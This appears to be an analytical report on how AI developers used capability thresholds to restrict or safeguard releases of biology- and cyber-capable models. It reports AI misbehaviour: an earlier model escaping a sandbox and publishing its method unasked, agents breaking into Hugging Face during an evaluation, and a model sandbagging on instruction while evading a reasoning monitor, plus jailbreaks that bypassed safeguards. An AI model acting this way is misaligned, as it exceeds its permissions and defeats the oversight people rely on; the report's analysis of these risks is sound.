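
Opus 4 scored above the rule-in line on one virology task, although it was allowed five attempts. On weapons knowledge, it scored far below the line and slightly worse than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but Anthropic considered those scores unreliable because people had graded the answers by hand.

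Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks, both in the middle zone where Anthropic's own scheme calls for further evaluation. The company cleared the model after weighing these scores with the red-teaming, in which Sonnet 4 had performed much like Sonnet 3.7. That judgement about the whole body of evidence may well have been right, but a stricter reader of the same numbers could have put both models under ASL-3.

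Anthropic also had to show that Opus 4 was well short of the next threshold, which concerns help to state weapons programmes, and it was confident that the model was. For instance, every model it tested scored clearly below the cutoff on four of six computational biology tasks.

### Why ruling out is hard

It would be unethical to have people try to build a biological weapon with a model's help, so every evaluation uses a proxy. Trials that ask for a written plan don't test manual skill, access to materials or persistence after failures. Anthropic described such trials as "substantially weaker proxies for real-world scenarios" but applied similar cut-offs to be conservative. Ho and Berg add that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous.

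To rule out a dangerous capability, evaluators must also estimate the most that anyone could get from the model, which depends on how they elicit its answers. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its earlier evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. On a set of questions about unusual biological engineering, Opus 4 averaged 45%, but it scored 81% when Anthropic counted the best of 30 attempts at each question. The company relied on the average, reasoning that an attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was correct, although an attacker with some expertise might recognise a few of the correct answers.

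Testers may not know which version of a model to test. They normally use versions without safety training, but on one of the virology tasks, the ordinary models scored higher.

Tests become unusable once models saturate them. Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2, had already beaten the expert average on the virology questions with images, so those questions could no longer help to clear any later model. Ho and Berg found that most publicly described biology benchmarks had also become saturated within about two years. Some of Anthropic's computational tasks had a related fault, since models could raise their scores by finding published answers. As models improve, a developer therefore loses the means to clear them, whether or not the danger has grown at the same rate.

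Halving the margin of error in the uplift trial would take about four times as many volunteers in each group, or 32 to 40. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compared seven developers that July, listed one trial for Anthropic and none for the other six.

### What ASL-3 changed

The main change for users was a new set of classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), these initially covered only biological weapons. They block a narrow range of material and occasionally stop a legitimate question. Organisations that need such material for their work can apply for an exemption, and Anthropic checks their legitimacy, security and record before granting one.

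In addition to the classifiers, Anthropic added slower monitoring of past conversations and a bounty for people who report universal jailbreaks, techniques that reliably defeat the safeguards across many questions. It promised to fix these vulnerabilities within days or weeks. On Anthropic's general test of harmful requests, the new measures raised the share of harmless responses from 98.43% to 98.76%. A small increase is to be expected, since most of those requests had nothing to do with biology. When Anthropic repeated the biology questions, the new measures blocked every harmful response.

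The security changes were larger, though customers would not have noticed them. Anthropic described more than 100 controls to protect the model weights. Two people must authorise access to the weights, and staff computers run only approved software. The company also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large, copying them out under this limit would take a long time, and the unusual traffic could reveal the theft.

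Any customer could still use Opus 4 for programming or office work, and access did not depend on vetting. The deployment measures were not meant to stop jailbreaks that work on only a few questions, or to hide single facts that are already easy to find. The security standard did not cover attacks by states that target Anthropic specifically.

The security requirement also did not cover sophisticated insiders. Until 14 May, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 extended the exclusion to other insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it narrowed the requirement eight days before the company first released a model under it.

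After launching Sonnet 3.7, which had shown some improvement on biological tasks, Anthropic decided to apply stronger protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not found them necessary. Domain testing still drove the decision, but much of the relevant testing was done on the previous model. Because Anthropic prepared early, it had the safeguards ready and did not have to withhold Opus 4 while it built them. The contrast with Sonnet 4 does not distinguish the effect of a domain threshold from that of a general level, because Opus 4 was stronger both overall and in biology.

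The designation was provisional. Anthropic said that it might relax the measures if further testing showed Opus 4 to be below the threshold.

### OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent

Eight weeks later, on 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites, run code and carry out long research tasks. The company made a similar decision on different evidence, treating the model as High in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached this level.

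Its scores barely separated the new system from older ones.

| Test | Comparison with people | ChatGPT agent's result |
|---|---|---|
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions | Average of 40% | Above 40%, but no better than earlier models |
| 108 open-ended questions on laboratory protocols | Median expert 42%, expert consensus 54% | Best of the models, but below both |
| Questions on tacit knowledge, which people usually gain by practice | 80th-percentile expert 63%, expert consensus 80% | Between the two |

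Outside specialists saw more of a change. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, chose ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four, while o3, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged 1.5. SecureBio thought the ability to gather and combine many sources would be particularly useful to a malicious actor. Seven other experts each used a version without refusals for three to five hours and, on average, rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10. They expected people who already had laboratory experience to benefit most. They thought the agent's mistakes could still cause a partly trained person to lose months of work.

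Browsing made the scores harder to interpret, since a model that finds an answer online may not have worked it out. OpenAI lowered one published result for o3 after removing contamination from online answers, but still treated all the scores as lower bounds.

OpenAI argued that its previous models had been "on the cusp" of High and that the agent was a little better. Each small improvement might look unimportant alone, but enough of them would take a model past the threshold, and no test would show when it crossed. OpenAI therefore activated the safeguards for High models and released the agent. It left the agent below High in cybersecurity, where it performed about as well as o3. In August, OpenAI applied the same precautionary rating in biology to gpt-5-thinking, again without definitive evidence.

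News reports easily blur the distinction between a precaution and a finding. Fortune (2025) correctly called the agent OpenAI's first product rated High for biological risk, but it also said that the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, when OpenAI had said only that it might.

### A test in a laboratory

None of this evidence showed whether a model's advice helps people do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of that question. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Those in the language model group could choose among models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, with the safety classifiers switched off. For eight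 weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers worked without instruction on five tasks that stood in for steps in producing a virus. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

The main outcome was success in all three core tasks. Four people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with the models reducing the success rate by about three quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times what it was without them.

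The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence against an effect of that size.

Other measures gave some evidence of a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

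The volunteers' experience helps explain the gap between these figures and the models' test scores. Models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the core tasks, and novices could not always recognise a bad answer. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model. However, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to a model, so more practised users might have done better with the same models.

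The trial is good evidence against a fivefold effect from mid-2025 models for this kind of novice and this kind of task, but it does not rule out a doubling. It also cannot settle whether Opus 4 had reached CBRN-3, because the volunteers used several models and the trial did not isolate the effect of any one. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks, which an attacker would have to combine. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate "worst-case" risk or applying it to systems with better tools. Newer models may help more.

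The trial weakens an inference developers might have drawn in 2025, that a model with expert-level scores on written questions would give beginners large gains. In Anthropic's planning exercise, Opus 4 multiplied the score by about 2.5, while the best estimate from the laboratory was 1.4. The two measures are not the same, but the laboratory estimate was lower, as sceptics of text-based tests had predicted.

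### Precaution without proof of uplift

Anthropic can accept every number in the trial and still defend its decision. Its rule was based on whether the company could exclude serious uplift, and an interval that reaches 2.62 does not exclude it. The results also appeared nine months after the launch. A company that waited for such a trial before adding safeguards would have left the model without them in the meantime, and its next model would probably have been on sale before the results came out.

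The underlying argument is about expected costs. Safeguards are worth having if

p × r × L > c

where p is the probability that the model is over the threshold, L is the expected harm if it is and nobody adds safeguards, r is the share of that harm that the safeguards prevent, and c is their cost. Take a 10% probability, an expected harm of $1 billion and safeguards that prevent half of it. The left side comes to $50 million. Safeguards that cost $20 million would be worthwhile, even though the model is probably below the threshold. These figures are invented, but they explain how someone can think that a model is probably safe and still want the classifiers.

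Ho and Berg reached a similar position by examining the evidence. They concluded that existing evaluations do not strongly support the claim that language models enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but they still thought Anthropic was "largely justified" because the tests made the risk plausible and could not rule it out. *Risky Business*, from the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), praised OpenAI for rating ChatGPT agent High without waiting for definitive evidence.

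A weakness of precaution is that if L is large enough, almost any value of p justifies some safeguard. A threshold that every new model might have reached no longer distinguishes between models. Saturated tests make this worse because they leave a developer with no way to lower p. The safeguards mostly burden legitimate biologists whose questions the classifiers block.

Whether a company should act without proof also depends on how much the action costs. Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to their models and still sold them to the public. With the invented figures above, a launch delay that cost $200 million would fail the test that the $20 million classifiers passed, unless it prevented far more harm or the company had better evidence that the model was dangerous.

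## Claude Mythos Preview and its restricted release

Anthropic's precautions for Claude Opus 4 still allowed it to sell the model to anyone. Less than a year later, on 7 April 2026, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, which were to use it to find and repair flaws in important software. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic was concerned the model could make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

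Anthropic restricted the release on its own judgement, based on its test results in one domain. The formal gate in its written policy did not require the restriction.

### What the tests found

Many of Anthropic's older cyber tests were capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 35 of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a public set, with ten attempts at each. The model succeeded every time, and Anthropic concluded that the set was no longer informative enough about the newest models. In CyberGym, a harder benchmark, models try to reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real open-source software from a short description of each. Mythos Preview scored 83% with one try per flaw, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, its strongest predecessor.

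The gap was wider when the models had to turn a flaw into a working attack. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla then repaired, but it had exploited them only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic turned this task into a test of 250 trials on the old version of the browser. Mythos Preview succeeded reliably and could exploit four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. The test left out some of Firefox's defences, so a success was not a complete attack on a Firefox user.

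Anthropic put more weight on software in current use. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the access programme, reports that the model found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting it. The developers had fixed both by the time of the announcement. For many other flaws, Anthropic withheld details until a fix was ready, so in April outsiders had to take the total largely on trust.

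Outside testers also tried the model on practice networks with weaknesses that are common in real ones, such as outdated software and reused passwords. It was the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated ten hours or more. It failed on a network that imitated industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The results suggest that the model could attack a small, poorly defended company network without help. They are weaker evidence about well-defended networks, because the practice networks lacked many of the defences that real companies use.

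The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a simulated network attack with 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April, and a newer checkpoint (saved version of the model) completed it in 6 of 10 in May. With so few attempts, the increase could easily be due to chance. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, two equally capable versions would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time. But even one success shows that a model can carry out such an attack from beginning to end.

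Small differences in reliability at each step also become large differences in success over a long attack. Under the simplifying assumption that every step is equally hard and one failure ends the attempt, a model completes a 32-step attack with probability p³², where p is its chance of success at each step. Raising p from about 96.3% to about 98.4% would double the success rate from three attempts in ten to six in ten.

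### A decision the policy did not require

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 2 April, five days before the announcement. It lists four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, opportunities for high-stakes sabotage by an AI system, and the automation of research and development. As in version 3.0, none concerns cyberattacks. OpenAI's framework does cover cyberattacks, and OpenAI later rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity.

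In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic states that its decision against general release "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The rest of the card is consistent with that:

| Threshold | Anthropic's finding for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Hard to be confident either way, but with classifiers and other protections the risk was "very low but not negligible" |
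| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Not crossed, and the risk would stay low even after a general release |
| High-stakes sabotage | Applied to this model and some earlier ones, with very low overall risk |
| Automated research and development | Not crossed, though Anthropic was less confident of this than for any earlier model |

Anthropic could probably have sold the model to the public without breaking its policy. It had already sold Opus 4 with similar protections against biological misuse. The policy also left it free to be stricter, because an appendix allows the company to withhold a model in circumstances the policy does not cover. Anthropic had clarified this wording in the April revision.

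Anthropic had most parts of a release gate, but it had not written a threshold beforehand that tied its finding to its decision. Mythos Preview is therefore good evidence that domain evaluations can constrain a release, but not that written gates constrain releases.

General ability affected access to the model less than the cyber results did, which kept it from public release. Early in training, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be very capable overall, so for the first time it kept a new model out of its staff's coding tools for 24 hours while a team checked for misaligned behaviour. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February. Anthropic also combined hundreds of benchmarks into one index of general capability, on which its models were improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it split the trend. It used the index to judge whether AI was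 speeding up AI research, and concluded that the faster progress was due to human researchers. However, Anthropic attributes the model's cyber skill to its general strength in coding and reasoning.

Anthropic's stated reason for restricting the model was its cyber capability, not its behaviour. In one test, a simulated user told an earlier version to break out of a closed computer and contact the researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method on public websites, which nobody had requested. Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky these early versions were when it first gave them to staff, but it considered the final version much improved and the remaining risk manageable.

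Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, defends the restricted release by comparing it with OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold its language model GPT-2 at first. OpenAI was taking a general precaution because it did not know what the model might do, and GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. Anthropic knew of a specific danger: if it had released the model to everyone, anyone with a credit card could have found ways to break into nearly all the world's software. Knowing the specific danger also makes it easier to choose a remedy, since the company can give the model to the people who repair that software.

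### Who got access, and on what terms

Project Glasswing began with eleven partners besides Anthropic: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They could use the model only for defensive work, such as searching code for flaws or testing their own systems by attacking them.

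Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Once those ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Partners agreed to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

The safeguards relied on vetting users. Classifiers sorted suspicious requests into three groups, ranging from work that is almost never innocent, such as writing a computer worm, to work that usually is, such as looking for vulnerabilities. They alerted Anthropic but did not block the requests, because a defender may need to build an exploit to find out how serious a flaw is. In terms of Anterola and colleagues' formula, Anthropic reduced the exposure factor without reducing the model's ability.

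Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reported that the programme's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the programme, each of which had to meet its security requirements.

### Objections to the choice of partners

One objection is that the programme concentrated power. A private company had a tool that could find serious flaws in every major operating system, and it decided who else could use it. Many of those it chose were already among the largest technology companies, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offered the model to participants through their cloud services. Anthropic argued that these partners' systems make up a very large part of what attackers target, so repairing them protects people who never use the model. An independent body with public and private members would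 answer the objection better, but in April Anthropic had only suggested that such a body might be best suited to run such work in the medium term.

The programme also protected some defenders sooner than others. A hospital that depends on a small software supplier gained little if the supplier was outside the programme, and even a fix from a large partner helps only those who install it. By Anthropic's own account, the danger to those left out was serious. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes a leaked draft in which the company warned of models whose attacks would "far outpace the efforts of defenders". Anthropic reached some of those left out by giving $4 million to open-source security organisations, a small sum compared with the credits, and by letting maintainers of open-source software apply for access. A general release would have given everyone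 access at once, including attackers, who would probably have been quicker to use the model than a hospital with few security staff.

Anthropic also had commercial reasons for the restriction. Calling a model too dangerous to sell is good publicity, and free credits can turn large companies into paying customers. Computing power may also have been scarce. Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much per token as the models that followed it in June, and even then Anthropic limited use of the new public model on its subscription plans until it had more capacity. But the restriction also meant giving up the revenue from selling its best model to the public for two months. Anthropic said it aimed to release models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous answers, and it did so in June. That sequence fits the safety explanation, but it would also fit if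 Anthropic had also needed time to make the model cheaper.

### One model under two names

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

| | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 |
| Users | Glasswing participants | The public | Glasswing participants at first |
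| Cyber misuse | Monitored | Blocked | Cyber safeguards lifted |
| Price per million tokens, in and out | $25 and $125 | $10 and $50 | $10 and $50 |

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), classifiers detect requests to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to train a rival model on its answers. The older Claude Opus 4.8 then replies instead, and the user receives a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions in early data. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to catch some harmless requests, and for the time being it sent most biology questions to Opus 4.8. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks.

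Anthropic judged these safeguards now strong enough for a general release. People competing for rewards had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic warned that it probably could not prevent such jailbreaks completely. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could detect them before anyone used them widely.

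Anthropic wrote that Mythos-class models had "reached a threshold where they present significant risks", but its policy still contained no such threshold for cybersecurity. The restricted and public versions differed only in their safeguards, so both would have the same general intelligence level.

### Why Fable 5 went offline

Three days after the launch, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer to comply with a US government order. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order. It used export controls, which are legal limits on transferring technology to foreigners. Ghaffary and Eastland explain in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic needed permission before any foreign national could use either model, wherever that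 person lived. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, and the order covered some of its own staff.

The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The cause, which emerged later, was that researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that officials believed the technique gave Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos.

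Anthropic disagreed. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost no uplift over other available tools. However, Anthropic made the comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

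It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked a larger number of harmless coding requests. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a letter, described by Ghaffary and Eastland, that the company had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models.

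Concern about one domain had again restricted a release, but this time a government imposed the restriction. Its immediate reason was a weakness in the safeguards, and no company threshold was involved. The order also led to complaints about who should choose a model's users. Anthropic had chosen the customers for Mythos Preview itself, but two months later OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as disliking "the idea of the government picking the customers".

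### Flexibility and its price

Anthropic's decision in April did not depend on a written rule, so the company could act on a danger its policy did not cover. It did not have to decide how much help with hacking is too much, or design a test to measure it, at a time when models were saturating its existing tests. It could also tailor the restriction to the danger, leaving the model's full abilities available to the people who would repair the flaws.

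The same freedom would have allowed Anthropic to sell Mythos Preview to everyone in April. Critics could have called that reckless, but they could not have pointed to a broken commitment. A company under more financial pressure, or with different executives, might release a model with similar results. Customers also could not plan for the next model, because they did not know which result would lead Anthropic to restrict it or which safeguards would then allow its release.

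The lack of a standard harmed customers in the dispute over Fable 5. Anthropic had called its safeguards robust enough, but it and the government had not agreed on how to decide how serious a bypass was. They drew opposite conclusions from the same report, and customers lost the model while the two sides negotiated. Anthropic argued that the government should block releases only through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic's own decision in April not to sell a new product had not followed a published standard, although this does less harm to customers than withdrawing a product they already use.

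Afterwards, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score how much a jailbreak lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little work it takes and how easily others could obtain it. A jailbreak that only reproduced what weaker models can do would score low on the first measure. Anthropic also promised designated government partners early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, so that the partners could test the safeguards before a broad release.

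On 6 October, Anthropic also made access for defenders more regular by opening an expanded programme with three tiers. Security professionals can apply for the tier that suits their work, and Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into one of them. These steps clarify who may use a powerful model and how to judge a failure of its safeguards, but not how capable at hacking a model must be before Anthropic restricts it. Anthropic revised its scaling policy twice more that spring, and its summaries of the changes mention no cyber threshold.

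## GPT-6 Astra, rated Critical in cybersecurity and described as AGI

GPT-6 Astra is the case that comes closest to a direct comparison between a domain-specific capability rating and a general intelligence level. OpenAI tested it in August 2026 against a cyber threshold published 16 months earlier, whereas Anthropic had no written cyber threshold when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview. Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity. Within a week of the rating, people were arguing about whether Astra was AGI, because it had scored 99.9% in one version of a test of general reasoning.

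### The Preparedness Framework of April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a domain if a model could plausibly cause such harm, evaluations can measure the ability, and the harm would be new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm counts as new if nobody could cause it on the same scale, or as cheaply, with existing tools such as those of 2021. Three domains meet these criteria. Persuasion, which the 2023 version included, is not one of them, and OpenAI now handles it mainly through its usage policies.

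| Domain | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks | Attacks well-defended systems by itself, with new exploits or new strategies |
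| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it can automate attacks from start to finish against "reasonably hardened targets", or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations. Hardened software has extra defences that make its flaws difficult to exploit. A model with tools reaches Critical if it can find and exploit zero-day flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human guidance, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI does not specify how many systems count as "many".

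A High model needs safeguards before release and security controls while OpenAI develops it. In cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what would meet a Critical standard. It had not done so in April 2025, when its examples of safeguards covered only the High level. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

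OpenAI may release a model rated High or Critical if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so a Critical rating was never a ban on release. This standard replaced the first framework's rule, which depended on a model's score after safeguards were applied. OpenAI now considers repeating the capability tests on a safeguarded model a flawed method, and it assesses each safeguard separately.

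OpenAI starts with automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold" set in advance. A result above the threshold suggests that the model may have reached High or Critical, but OpenAI also judges all the evidence before making a finding. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report and describe the protections in a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, reviews both reports and makes a recommendation.

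The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. The same person appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group, so the group cannot delay a decision by withholding advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Unlike Google, OpenAI names its decision-makers, but only its own board can overrule its management.

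The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly capable model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that a change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must still be more protective than the rival's.

### From warning to release in 27 days

On the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls, which included isolated test environments, encrypted model weights and restricted network access. It also began to monitor every use of Astra as an autonomous agent and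 said it would work with government agencies and safety organisations to test the model.

OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. Once it judged them sufficient, it announced the formal Critical rating and the clearance for release together in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September. It launched the model on 3 September.

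The rating was only one reason for the delay. In July, agents running on other OpenAI models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, and OpenAI was already tightening its training controls in response. OpenAI gave no original launch date for Astra, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the rating delayed its release.

The finding clearly affected who could use which abilities. Ordinary customers received Astra with its full cyber safeguards. OpenAI at first limited advanced security work to a small group of testers, and planned to extend it to verified defenders through an access level called Daybreak Blue. It warned that the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, including for people whose work was unrelated to security.

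### What the cyber tests found

The most striking score was also one of the least reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives Astra 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives the flawed code and the patch that fixed it, and must turn the flaw into an attack. Graders check for 16 milestones, from reaching the flawed code to running any program the attacker wants. The score is

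(1/41) × Σ (cᵢ / 16)

where cᵢ is the number of milestones that the model reaches on flaw i in five attempts. If any attempt runs the attacker's own code, the model receives all 16.

A perfect score shows that Astra can exploit each flaw, but not that it does so every time. If each attempt on any flaw had an independent 60% chance of success, Astra would have a 99% chance of exploiting a given flaw at least once in five attempts, and about a 66% chance of exploiting all 41 with five attempts at each.

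OpenAI also suspected contamination, meaning that Astra had learned about the flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it used a different V8 flaw that it recalled from the historical record. OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws made public after Astra's training data ended. Astra ran its own code far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. It also found two unreported flaws and used them in its attacks. These two are better evidence than the perfect score because they could not have been in its training data.

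OpenAI's other tests showed large gains over Sol. In one, a model has to work out how a program works without seeing its source code. Astra solved 99.2% of these challenges within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol. In another, Astra broke 10 of 22 programs inspired by those in OpenAI's systems, and Sol broke one. Nearly all of the flaws used to break them were zero-days.

The expert assessments came closest to the wording of the threshold. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system, standard tools and a goal. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra could run code outside the browser's sandbox. The specialists then found that the version they had supplied lacked some of the defences in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack,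 which it did after 12 more hours. On the operating system, Astra needed less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

Two targets may not count as "many" systems, and the request to adapt the browser attack was a small human intervention. In tests for OpenAI by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Its successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

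OpenAI could have relied on Irregular's result to keep Astra's rating at High. It gave more weight to its own browser and operating system tests, which led to the stricter Critical rating. Those tests allowed long runs with up to 64 copies of the model working together, so they may have drawn out more of Astra's ability than Irregular's did.

As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology. The model passed three of four indicative thresholds, one of them only because OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. Astra answered 63% of the questions on practical laboratory knowledge correctly, against a threshold of 80%, and counting refusals raised its score to 90%. OpenAI's method prevents refusals from masking a dangerous ability, but Astra might have answered some of the refused questions incorrectly. The model stayed below all four of OpenAI's indicative thresholds for Critical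 biology.

Astra's ability to underperform on purpose, known as sandbagging, makes such low results less certain. When OpenAI told it to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide this, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. These tests show only that Astra can sandbag when told to. Sandbagging lowers scores, so it could not have produced the Critical rating in cybersecurity, but it could make a model look safely below a threshold in another domain.

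### What the safeguards could stop

OpenAI had to protect against both malicious users and harmful actions that Astra might take without being asked. To counter malicious users, it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and answers, and applied stricter limits to suspicious accounts.

In a set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The gap somewhat overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI chose prompts designed to defeat its earlier models. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an automated attacker not used in Astra's training, to check that Astra had not just learned to recognise familiar attacks.

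A refusal rate of 91.5% would be weak protection by itself. If an attacker tried ten different jailbreaks and each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

Real attempts are not independent, and a successful one would still have to get past the classifiers, which OpenAI switched off for this test. Four outside companies tested the full set of protections and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company added defences against them before launch.

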